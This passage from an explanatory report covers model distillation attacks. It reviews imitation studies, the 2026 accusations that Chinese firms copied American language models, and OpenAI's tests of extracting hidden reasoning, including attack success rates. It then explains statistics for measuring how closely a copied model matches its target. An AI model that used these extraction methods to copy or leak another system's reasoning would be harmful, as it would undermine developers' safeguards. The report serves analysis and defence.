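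With more imitation data, the surrogates also became more cautious, like ChatGPT, producing less toxic text and declining more requests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation transfers manner much more easily than knowledge, because a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on enormous amounts of text. They acknowledged that they had used only simple methods of collecting data and that training with rewards might work better.

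### Learning from a target's actions

Newer targets are harder to compare by the form of their replies. Many are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The service usually hides these steps and returns at most a summary. Many newer targets also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running programs or using other software.

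The hidden steps are attractive training data because they show how the target reached its answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, lists training on them among the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation. But Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) found in *CoT-Proxy* that a copier can make progress without them.

Their surrogates learned from records of the target's actions, with the reasoning section of each training example left empty. To keep the surrogates from losing abilities they already had, the researchers added a penalty that grew as each surrogate's probabilities on its own earlier texts moved away from their original values. When tested with reasoning switched on, the surrogates reasoned in their own style but acted more like the target, even though no training example combined the two.

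A second version added a short summary of the target's reasoning to each example, after the empty space. The main tests used AppWorld, a set of tasks that an agent completes through simulated everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B are public models with about 4 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B is a newer one. GPT-5.6 Luna is a proprietary OpenAI model.

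| Surrogate | Target | Training data | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | AppWorld | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | AppWorld | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and summaries | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 28% |

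Summaries of the reasoning helped more than size: a small surrogate trained with them did better than one eight times as large trained on actions alone. OpenAI's own service provided the summaries used to copy Luna, so hiding the full reasoning did not prevent a large gain.

These figures compare each surrogate with its own earlier performance, so 48 percent does not mean 48 percent of Luna's ability. By using the public target instead, a copier could have raised the small surrogate from 7 to 35 percent without querying any proprietary model. That is 28 of the 41 points gained from Luna, so querying Luna added roughly 13 points. This estimate is uncertain because the two sets of training examples may have differed in more than their source.

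Success rates also leave open how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches Luna's, since they don't show which tasks each model failed or how.

### OpenAI's comparison of visible and hidden reasoning

OpenAI tested more directly how much hidden reasoning helps someone copy a model, since it has its own models' full reasoning, which outsiders normally lack. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a company post of 20 November 2026, describes the study and announces stronger defences against copying.

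The researchers trained two surrogates, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a target's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained on the target's exact reasoning, and the other on what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the target's exchanges with software tools. The researchers then tested how much cybersecurity ability each surrogate had gained. Because both started from the same model, the form of the reasoning could explain a difference between them, provided the rest of their training also matched.

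After the first stage of training, in which the surrogates learned to imitate the examples, the one trained on exact reasoning generally did better than the one trained on visible content. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, reports that after a second stage it stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the surrogate trained on visible content did better.

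*OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news agency report on Asianet Newsable, identifies the second stage as reinforcement learning and the computation as the inference budget, which is the amount of computation a model may use while working on a problem. It mentions that the advantage of exact reasoning persisted at higher budgets but omits the reversal at lower ones, which makes OpenAI's result look stronger than it was.

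The reversal may have happened because the surrogate trained on exact reasoning had learned to work through problems at length, which helps only if it has room to finish. The surrogate trained on summaries may have learned to be brief. Neither news report gives the scores, so the size of the advantage at either end is unclear.

According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. The result supports this conclusion if the copier stops after imitation or can run the surrogate at a high budget. The support is much weaker otherwise, because further training removed the advantage at the lower budgets. Together with the findings of Kopiczko and colleagues, the result suggests that a copier can learn a lot from what any customer sees.

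OpenAI chose the target, the surrogates and the tests, and measured the result itself. It had an interest in showing that the reasoning it protects is valuable. This doesn't make the result wrong, and a company inventing results to promote its defences would be unlikely to include the reversal at lower budgets. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the exact reasoning.

The study also measured the surrogates' ability rather than their similarity to the target. Because it compared two kinds of copying, the difference between them shows how much exact reasoning adds, not how much of the target's ability either surrogate acquired.

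The post also reports how often automated attackers got OpenAI's models to reveal their reasoning. These rates measure how often an attacker obtains training material, not how good a surrogate that material would produce. In OpenAI's tests, attackers extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable.

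Earlier in 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through a weakness that the companies have since addressed. Raymond (2026) notes in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the researchers did not show that the recovered text was enough to build a model equal to the originals.

### Ability without likeness, and likeness without proof

A surrogate can gain ability from a target without adopting its other behaviour. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open model, to improve their financial reasoning. Four judges then rated the models' answers for censorship on 76 pairs of questions, each matching a politically sensitive question about China with a similar but non-sensitive one. DeepSeek's model scored 45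 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions than on the others. The surrogates improved at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at the level of the American model before this training.

This appears to contradict the 2023 finding that surrogates adopt the target's caution. The difference is probably due to the choice of training data. Broad conversations with ChatGPT included refusals, while training on finance would give a surrogate few chances to learn how DeepSeek's model answers questions about Chinese politics. A high score on the copied task is therefore poor evidence of how the surrogate will behave on other tasks.

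The same study includes a baseline that many imitation papers lack, a model trained on its own outputs. That model reached the same finance score as one trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Training did improve the score, but using the more advanced target's outputs produced no measurable further gain. Yu and his co-authors work for CTGT, which released one of the resulting models, and they measured its performance themselves.

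Similar wording can't prove that one model learned from another. In a test described in the Indian Express article *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers gave open models the first few words of a proprietary model's reasoning on 90 questions and compared how they continued. Some continuations were strikingly similar to the proprietary model's, but the researchers wrote that this measure of overlap "cannot causally establish distillation". Two models could also sound alike because they were trained on similar public text, or on public data that already contained the proprietary model's output.

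### Narrow and broad abilities after 2023

The newer results strengthen the 2023 conclusion about narrow imitation and extend it to harder tasks. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues copied the ability to answer short factual questions, but their surrogates trained on broad conversations did not improve at programming. Kopiczko and colleagues' surrogates improved at tasks that take many steps, including software repair. The claim that surrogates learn only style from imitation is therefore out of date for skills a copier deliberately targets. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that a developer can aim at specific skills by choosing what to ask the proprietary model and how often.

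Measured success on a narrow task also depends on how well the copier uses the answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested defences that change a target's outputs to make them less useful for training. Surrogates trained with more weight on the most valuable examples recovered substantially more ability on mathematics problems than those trained with equal weight on every example. A low score from a simple attack may therefore underestimate what a more careful copier could achieve. The 2023 experiments also had this limitation.

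The evidence on broad abilities has changed less. OpenAI's study, *CoT-Proxy* and the finance experiment each concern particular skills, so none tests whether imitation can match a target across everything it does. They don't overturn the 2023 conclusion about broad imitation, though that conclusion rests on old models and simple methods. Gudibande and colleagues allowed that a better starting model or far more data could overcome the limits they found, and starting models have since improved. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a surrogate's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computation is available for training.

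Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weak starting model would take imitation data closer to the scale of pretraining, which they put at about a thousand times the 150 million tokens they had. That would be about 150 billion tokens, or 300 million replies at 500 tokens each. A stronger starting model should need fewer replies, since the copier would have to collect them only for what that model could not already do.

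## Reports of large-scale copying by companies and governments

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying on a far larger scale than any of the imitation experiments above. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The estimate by Gudibande and colleagues implies that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weak starting model would take about twice as many replies, or 300 million, at 500 tokens each. If the exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain about as much text as that estimate requires.

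A lack of data may therefore no longer prevent broad imitation. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how closely Alibaba's models came to resemble Claude.

### The accusations of 2026

Three American developers publicly reported copying attempts in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. Google did not name any firm. It inferred from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said that its systems had recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. Google did not report how closely any surrogate matched Gemini, and the campaign may not have produced one.

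On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages in which OpenAI accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and describes how Chinese firms combine generated data, data cleaning and training on preferences. The quoted passages don't include the number of queries or any measure of the resulting models.

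Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with much more detail. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were behind over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which it called fraudulent. It listed the skills each firm targeted, mainly reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. It gave no fidelity figure or test score for any model trained on the answers.

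In April a White House memo, reported by ASIS International, made the same accusation against China in general. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba for the first time. The news site CyberScoop reports 28.8 million interactions, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates.

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese firms of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives separate counts for several of them, including Zhipu (known as Z.AI outside China). On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarises the numbers.

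The table lists the volumes. A dash means that the source gives no dates.

| Published | Reported by | Accused | Volume | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | No firm named | Over 100,000 prompts | — |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | — |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | — |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | — |
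| June | CyberScoop and Uren, from Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | 22 April to 5 June |
| 10 September | CNA, from Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July |
| 10 September | Infobae, from Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July |
| 10 September | Infobae, from Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July |
| 10 September | Infobae, from Anthropic | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges | June and July |
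| 30 September | Tom's Hardware, from OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, in part | 16,000 requests | 24 and 25 July |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

The developers differ in how much they disclose about who was responsible. In February Anthropic said it had matched network addresses, account data and infrastructure to each firm "with high confidence", in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims without Anthropic's records, but this kind of evidence could identify who sent the queries.

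OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and was unsure whether the rest was related. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link and declined to add any, for security reasons. OpenAI also described the requests as "not necessarily successful". According to Tom's Hardware, it did not give a success rate, name the models targeted or estimate how many of the 4,000 users had ties to Moonshot. The 16,000 requests are therefore an upper limit on what those users obtained on the two busiest days, and an unknown share of that went to Moonshot.

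### What a count of exchanges measures

Anthropic's account suggests that not all of the 13 million exchanges were training examples pairing a question with Claude's answer. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A model trained on such grades learns to write answers that Claude rates highly, which may differ from the answers Claude would write. Anthropic also says that firms use Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which case the new model has to find its own solutions.

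Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model architectures. This work could improve Alibaba's next model without making it more like Claude. Neither Infobae nor CNA reports how many of the 151 million exchanges went to each use.

A developer may also have tampered with the answers. Google says its defences can degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's outputs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes official advice to send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. If a developer did this, some of the answers counted would have come from a model other than the intended target.

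Even an accurate count of training examples would be a poor guide to how closely a surrogate matches the proprietary model. Gudibande and colleagues found that a small set of narrow questions improved a surrogate more than a far larger set of broad conversations. So 16,000 successful extractions aimed at one skill might improve a surrogate more than millions of mixed exchanges.

The size of a campaign is better evidence of intent. Piyush Sharma, who runs a security company, told CyberScoop that with the volume attributed to Alibaba in June, "the goal was clearly replication". A firm is unlikely to collect 28.8 million answers by accident. But this inference is only about what Alibaba wanted, and a firm that wanted only Claude's programming skill could have sent as many queries.

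### From the traffic to a particular model

To show that copying worked, an accuser would have to connect the copied answers to a finished model and estimate how much they improved it. The strongest published evidence for the first step concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched the company's public plans. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that records of Claude's reasoning were used to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen models.

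The US government has made the most sweeping claims. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, lists the models that several of the firms drew on and the skills they took. Its entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't report how closely the Chinese models match the American ones, or estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the data.

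The agencies nevertheless call distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which can't establish it without evidence of what else went into the models and how much distillation contributed to their capabilities. The agencies also say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper. That is plausible, since developers usually use the technique for those reasons, but the agencies' summary gives no figures.

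At least one detail in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. The original R1 therefore could not have learned from GPT-5, though the agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

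The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to train Kimi K3. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says that only one case of illicit distillation involved a model of that class. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up and turned to an older model. If that is the one case, the agencies' claim about Moonshot must rest on information that Anthropic left out of its report. The agencies may well have such information, but they don't present it in their entry for Moonshot.

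The accounts of Zhipu's copying agree more closely. The agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges, which would come to 1.7 billion tokens at 500 tokens each. This is a rough check, and the agencies may have got their figure from the developers.

In its September report, Anthropic tries to estimate the "uplift" AI gives to cyberattacks, which is the difference between the harm done with AI and the harm that would have happened without it. The same idea could be applied to copying by comparing Qwen's performance with and without Claude's answers in its training data. Only Alibaba could run that comparison exactly. Outsiders can at best approximate it with experiments like the one on financial reasoning by Yu and colleagues, where a model trained on its own outputs did as well as one trained on DeepSeek's.

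### The replies

Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the accused firms DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

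In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's September post doesn't settle whether K3 was distilled. Moonshot was already answering questions about the model in July, so anything extracted in the last week of that month may have come too late to help train it.

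Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers are themselves being sued for training on other people's work without permission. The lawsuits are relevant to whether the developers' complaint is fair, but not to how similar the models are.

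Commentators have sometimes claimed more than the disclosures support. Just Security concluded from the February accusations that China's gains in efficiency clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". This is probably true in the weak sense that the collected answers helped somewhat, because firms are unlikely to keep collecting millions of answers that don't help. But the February posts don't show whether the answers accounted for most of the gains or only a small part.

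### Scoring nearly as well

Kimi K3 is a good test of the argument that a rival model must be a copy because it performs almost as well. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance but consistently beat the other models tested. This is Moonshot's own assessment, and it describes only K3's ability.

As with classifiers, two language models with similar scores can still disagree on many questions. A rival could also have reached its score without imitation, by training on similar public text or the same kinds of question, or by using published methods.

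Many of the accused firms also seem to have copied from several targets at once. The agencies' list for Moonshot has 18 entries from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Using several targets helps make a model more capable, since it can learn from whichever is best at each task, but it limits how closely the model can match them all. If two targets give the same answer to only 70 percent of questions, a surrogate must contradict at least one of them on each of the other 30 percent, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85 percent. Its accuracy has no such limit and could exceed that of both targets.

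If the accusations are true, the firms were thieves in Jagielski and Papernot's sense, meaning they wanted a capable model and had no use for the target's mistakes. MiniMax's behaviour fits this description. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas a copier trying to match one particular model would have stayed with the old one.

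The copiers may have wanted a model that differed from Claude on some subjects. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic also expects illicitly distilled models to lack Claude's safeguards, which implies that they would match Claude poorly on dangerous requests, even where they write code as well as Claude does.

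Only a direct comparison of answers could show how alike two particular models are. The 90-question test described earlier found some striking similarities in reasoning, but these can't prove distillation.

Repeating such a comparison through a company's own website could also give misleading results. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations to Claude, and Infobae reports that Moonshot showed its customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. If so, a researcher who queried Kimi online during that period might have compared Claude with itself and found near-perfect agreement. When a firm publishes its model's weights, researchers can avoid this problem by running the model themselves.

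## How to measure fidelity when the training data are unknown

Comparing two models' answers requires a set of inputs and a way to score the results. Researchers who copy image classifiers have not settled on either. In their 2025 review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that none of three measures (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appeared in every paper. *Attackers Can Do Better*, also by Oliynyk and colleagues, lists the measures used in 44 papers. Of these, 12 gave both accuracy and fidelity, 6 gave only fidelity, and 26 gave accuracy without fidelity, so most did not report how often the copy agreed with its target.

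Two papers that use the same measure may still not be comparable, because their copiers had different advantages. The 2025 review sorts attacks by the copier's data, the form of the target's answers, and whether the target and surrogate shared an architecture. This gives 24 combinations, and Oliynyk and colleagues consider a comparison fair only between attacks in the same combination. The largest combination contains at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations contain none. Many papers also omit details readers need, and only seven state whether the target started from pretrained weights.

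Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state what the copier knew, report both accuracy and fidelity, and give the target's accuracy next to the surrogate's. They also recommend leaving standard test sets unchanged, looking for overlap between the copier's images and the target's training or test data, and counting the queries used to check the surrogate toward the query budget. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but someone copying a bank's loan model could not check for overlap with its training data, because only the bank knows what those data are.

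### What the copier loses

Someone who copies a loan model can measure the copy's fidelity without knowing which applicants would repay. They send the same applications to the copy and the original and count the matching decisions.

It is hard to decide which inputs to use when comparing the copy with the target. In a benchmark, the obvious choice is the test split, which comes from the same source as the target's training data. A copier who doesn't know that source has no obvious choice, and the inputs they pick can greatly change the measured fidelity. One copy of Amazon's emotion recogniser agreed with the service on 78 percent of posed photographs but only about a third of more ordinary ones.

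The copier also can't be sure that the target wasn't trained on the test inputs. A network usually answers its own training examples correctly, so if the test inputs include many of them, few of the target's mistakes will show up, and any accurate surrogate will agree with the target more often than it would on new inputs. Collecting new inputs after the target's release avoids most of this problem. If the correct answers are known, the copier can also compare the target's accuracy on old public data and on new data. A large drop on the new data suggests that the target had seen the old data, although the new data may simply be harder.

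Nor can an outsider retrain the target, so nobody outside the company can calculate retraining agreement for a commercial model.

### Choosing the reference inputs

The intended use of a copy is a better guide to choosing reference inputs than the owner's training data. A thief who copies a bank's loan model to sell decisions to small lenders should test the surrogate on those lenders' applicants, even if the bank trained its model on wealthier people. An auditor should test it on the people affected by the bank's decisions. It is safest to declare several sets of inputs before testing and report fidelity on each, since a copier who tries ten sets and reports only the best will overstate the match.

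One test set should represent the inputs the copy is expected to receive. Rare cases hardly appear in such a sample, so another set should consist of unusual inputs. For a loan model, these might be self-employed applicants, very old applicants, and people with no credit history.

Borderline cases need their own test set, because small differences between the models matter most there. The copier can find these cases with the halving search used in the attacks on linear models. If the bank refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000 but approves the same applicant at $40,000, six queries narrow the threshold to a range of about $160. A search of the surrogate alone would miss any boundary the surrogate had failed to learn. The copier should also state how close the cases are to the boundary, since even an excellent copy will place the threshold slightly differently and disagree on cases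 very near it.

Random inputs test parts of the input space that these sets may all miss. Tramèr and colleagues therefore reported two error rates for each copy. Their test error is the share of held-out records on which the target and the copy disagree. Their uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, and 10,000 of these were enough for a stable estimate. One of their targets was a neural network with 2,225 parameters, trained on census records. The table shows how often copies made with different numbers of queries agreed with it.

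| Queries | Agreement on test records | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With the smallest query budget, the copy disagreed with the target three times as often on uniform inputs as on test records, but with the largest budget it agreed slightly more often on the uniform inputs.

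Uniform inputs are most useful when a model has rules that ordinary data rarely trigger. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, notes that a copy can have high fidelity on natural data and still lack whole branches of a decision tree. It recommends adding uniform inputs when someone claims to have recovered a model's function. Suppose a loan model refuses everyone over 90. A sample of 2,000 ordinary applicants might include nobody that old, but about one in eight uniform inputs would trigger the rule if the form accepts ages from 18 to 100.

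Images sampled uniformly at random are noise. The ActiveThief target labels most noise "frog", so a surrogate could score well on it by always answering "frog". For loan records, uniform sampling produces impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of employment. Agreement on these inputs is evidence that the copier recovered the target's function, but it is a poor estimate of agreement on real customers' data.

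### Reweighting to the expected use

Suppose a copier tests a surrogate of the bank's loan model on 2,000 invented applications:

| Reference inputs | Applications | Same decision | Fidelity | Share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,600 | 1,552 | 97% | 50% |
| Unusual | 300 | 240 | 80% | 40% |
| Borderline | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,852 | 92.6% | 100% |

The overall figure of 92.6 percent depends on the copier's decision to make 80 percent of the applications ordinary ones. To estimate fidelity in use, the copier should instead weight each set's fidelity Fₖ by its share wₖ of real traffic:

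Σ wₖFₖ = 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.865.

The surrogate would therefore make the same decision as the bank for about 86.5 percent of real applicants. If 30 percent of applicants were ordinary, 50 percent unusual and 20 percent borderline, the two would agree on 81.1 percent. If the copier reports fidelity separately for each set, readers can apply their own weights.

Reweighting assumes that the test applications in each set resemble the real ones it represents. If the copier's unusual applicants are mostly self-employed but the bank's are mostly recent immigrants, reweighting the set won't correct the error.

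*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* showed in census experiments that surrogates with similar fidelity can also treat groups of people differently. An auditor should therefore count agreement separately for each group and record the direction of every disagreement. Suppose the surrogate is tested on 100 women and 100 men. If it refuses ten women whom the bank approved, approves ten men whom the bank refused, and otherwise agrees with the bank, its fidelity is 90 percent for both groups, but the gap between their approval rates shifts by 20 percentage points.

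### Correcting for chance

If both models approve 90 percent of the 2,000 applications, a surrogate that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 90 percent without learning anything about whom the bank refuses. The surrogate in the example scores only 2.6 points higher.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each model kept its own approval rate but made its decisions independently of the other:

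κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

By chance, both models would approve an applicant with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both would refuse with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.59. The surrogate that approves everyone has a kappa of zero.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* interprets kappa as a probability of copying. If a second classifier copies each of the first's answers with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks an answer at random with the same overall frequencies, kappa equals that fixed probability. The loan surrogate behaves as though it copied 59 percent of the bank's decisions and guessed the rest. The surrogate refuses 126 of the 200 applicants whom the bank refuses.

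This is only a statistical comparison, because a surrogate could reach a kappa of 0.59 without any queries. The bank's model presumably learned which applicants tend to repay, and a model trained on public loan records could learn the same thing. Kappa corrects for agreement due to the overall approval rates, but not for agreement due to both models correctly predicting repayment.

Kappa also changes with the mix of test cases. If both models approved only half the applications, the same 92.6 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.85. For comparing machines with people, the same paper recommends choosing inputs on which the people are right half the time, which makes kappa equal to the copying probability regardless of the machine's accuracy. A copier could adapt this by testing equal numbers of applicants whom the bank approves and refuses. Expected agreement would then be 50 percent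 whatever the surrogate's approval rate, although the test set would no longer resemble real traffic.

Geirhos and colleagues correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone by applying kappa to whether each model is right or wrong, and call the result error consistency. The measure requires true answers and works poorly when the two models' accuracies differ. Suppose a target is 90 percent accurate, and a surrogate is 96 percent accurate and errs only where the target does. Both are right or both are wrong on 94 percent of inputs, and the expected figure is 86.8 percent, so error consistency is only 0.55. No surrogate with 96 percent accuracy could score higher against this target. Error consistency is zero if only one of the models makes mistakes, and undefined if neither does.

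Error consistency also ignores whether two wrong answers are the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which takes account of this and of the models' confidence. If models 1 and 2 give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), their observed agreement on a question is

Σ p₁(o)p₂(o),

which is the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities would match. CAPA averages this over all the questions. For the expected agreement, it uses the average probability that each model gives to the right answer, and assumes that each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. It then combines the two figures in the same way as kappa. The copier can calculate the observed part from unlabelled inputs, but needs true answers for the expected part.

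CAPA can badly underrate a copy of an uncertain model. Suppose the target gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4 on every two-option question. A perfect copy has an observed agreement of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the copy's CAPA is zero. The copier should therefore calculate the target's CAPA with itself before interpreting a low score. The version for hard labels, which gives the chosen option a probability of 1, would be undefined here because both models would always be right, leaving no mistakes to compare.

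Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer that many unrelated models choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating how often other models agree on a wrong answer to each question. If a surrogate and its target share many more mistakes than this baseline predicts, the shared mistakes are better evidence that the surrogate learned something particular to the target.

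### How many inputs are enough

A fidelity figure is an estimate from a sample. If n inputs drawn independently from a reference set give a fidelity of F, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(F(1 − F) / n).

For the loan model, the margin is 0.8 percentage points for ordinary applications, 4.5 for unusual ones and 9.6 for borderline ones. The copier finds the margin for the reweighted figure by multiplying each set's F(1 − F) / n by the square of that set's weight, adding the results, and multiplying the square root of the sum by 1.96. The reweighted figure is 86.5 percent, plus or minus 2.1 points.

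Most of this uncertainty comes from the unusual applications, which make up 40 percent of the traffic but only 15 percent of the test. Sending 900 ordinary, 900 unusual and 200 borderline applications would have reduced the margin to about 1.4 points with the same number of queries.

A narrow margin of error does not correct for poorly chosen inputs. The unweighted 92.6 percent has a margin of only 1.1 points, so its range does not include 86.5 percent. Sending ten times as many applications in the same proportions would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

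The formula fails if the models never disagree, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose they really disagree on a share d of inputs. The chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ, and this falls to 5 percent when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a surrogate agrees with its target on all 300 test inputs, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Some of the small networks that Jagielski and colleagues recovered gave the same label as their targets on all 10,000 test digits, but they could still disagree on up to 0.03 percent of similar digits. Claims about small groups are unreliable for the same reason. A surrogate that agrees with a bank's model on all 30 applicants from a minority group could still disagree on nearly 10 percent of that group.

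For kappa and similar measures, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* recommends bootstrapping. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test results, with repetition allowed, and recalculates the measure. The evaluator repeats this many times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the values. For the loan surrogate's kappa of 0.59, the range would be about 0.53 to 0.65. In the paper's simulations of error consistency, the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. The paper also reports that many published differences between vision models were too small to be statistically significant, so a difference between two surrogates may also be due to chance.

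### Scores, changing answers and text

Agreement on labels ignores confidence, so Tramèr and colleagues also compared the two models' class probabilities p and q, using the distance ½ Σ |p − q|. If two loan models both approve an applicant, one with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.99, the distance is 0.48, out of a maximum of 1.

Tramèr and colleagues also copied a face recogniser, with an average distance of around 0.001 between the two models' scores. They then used the copy to reconstruct faces from the training data, and the results looked the same as those made with the original. Matching labels alone would not have shown that the copy was good enough for this. But if a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, the copier can't verify a match as close as 0.001.

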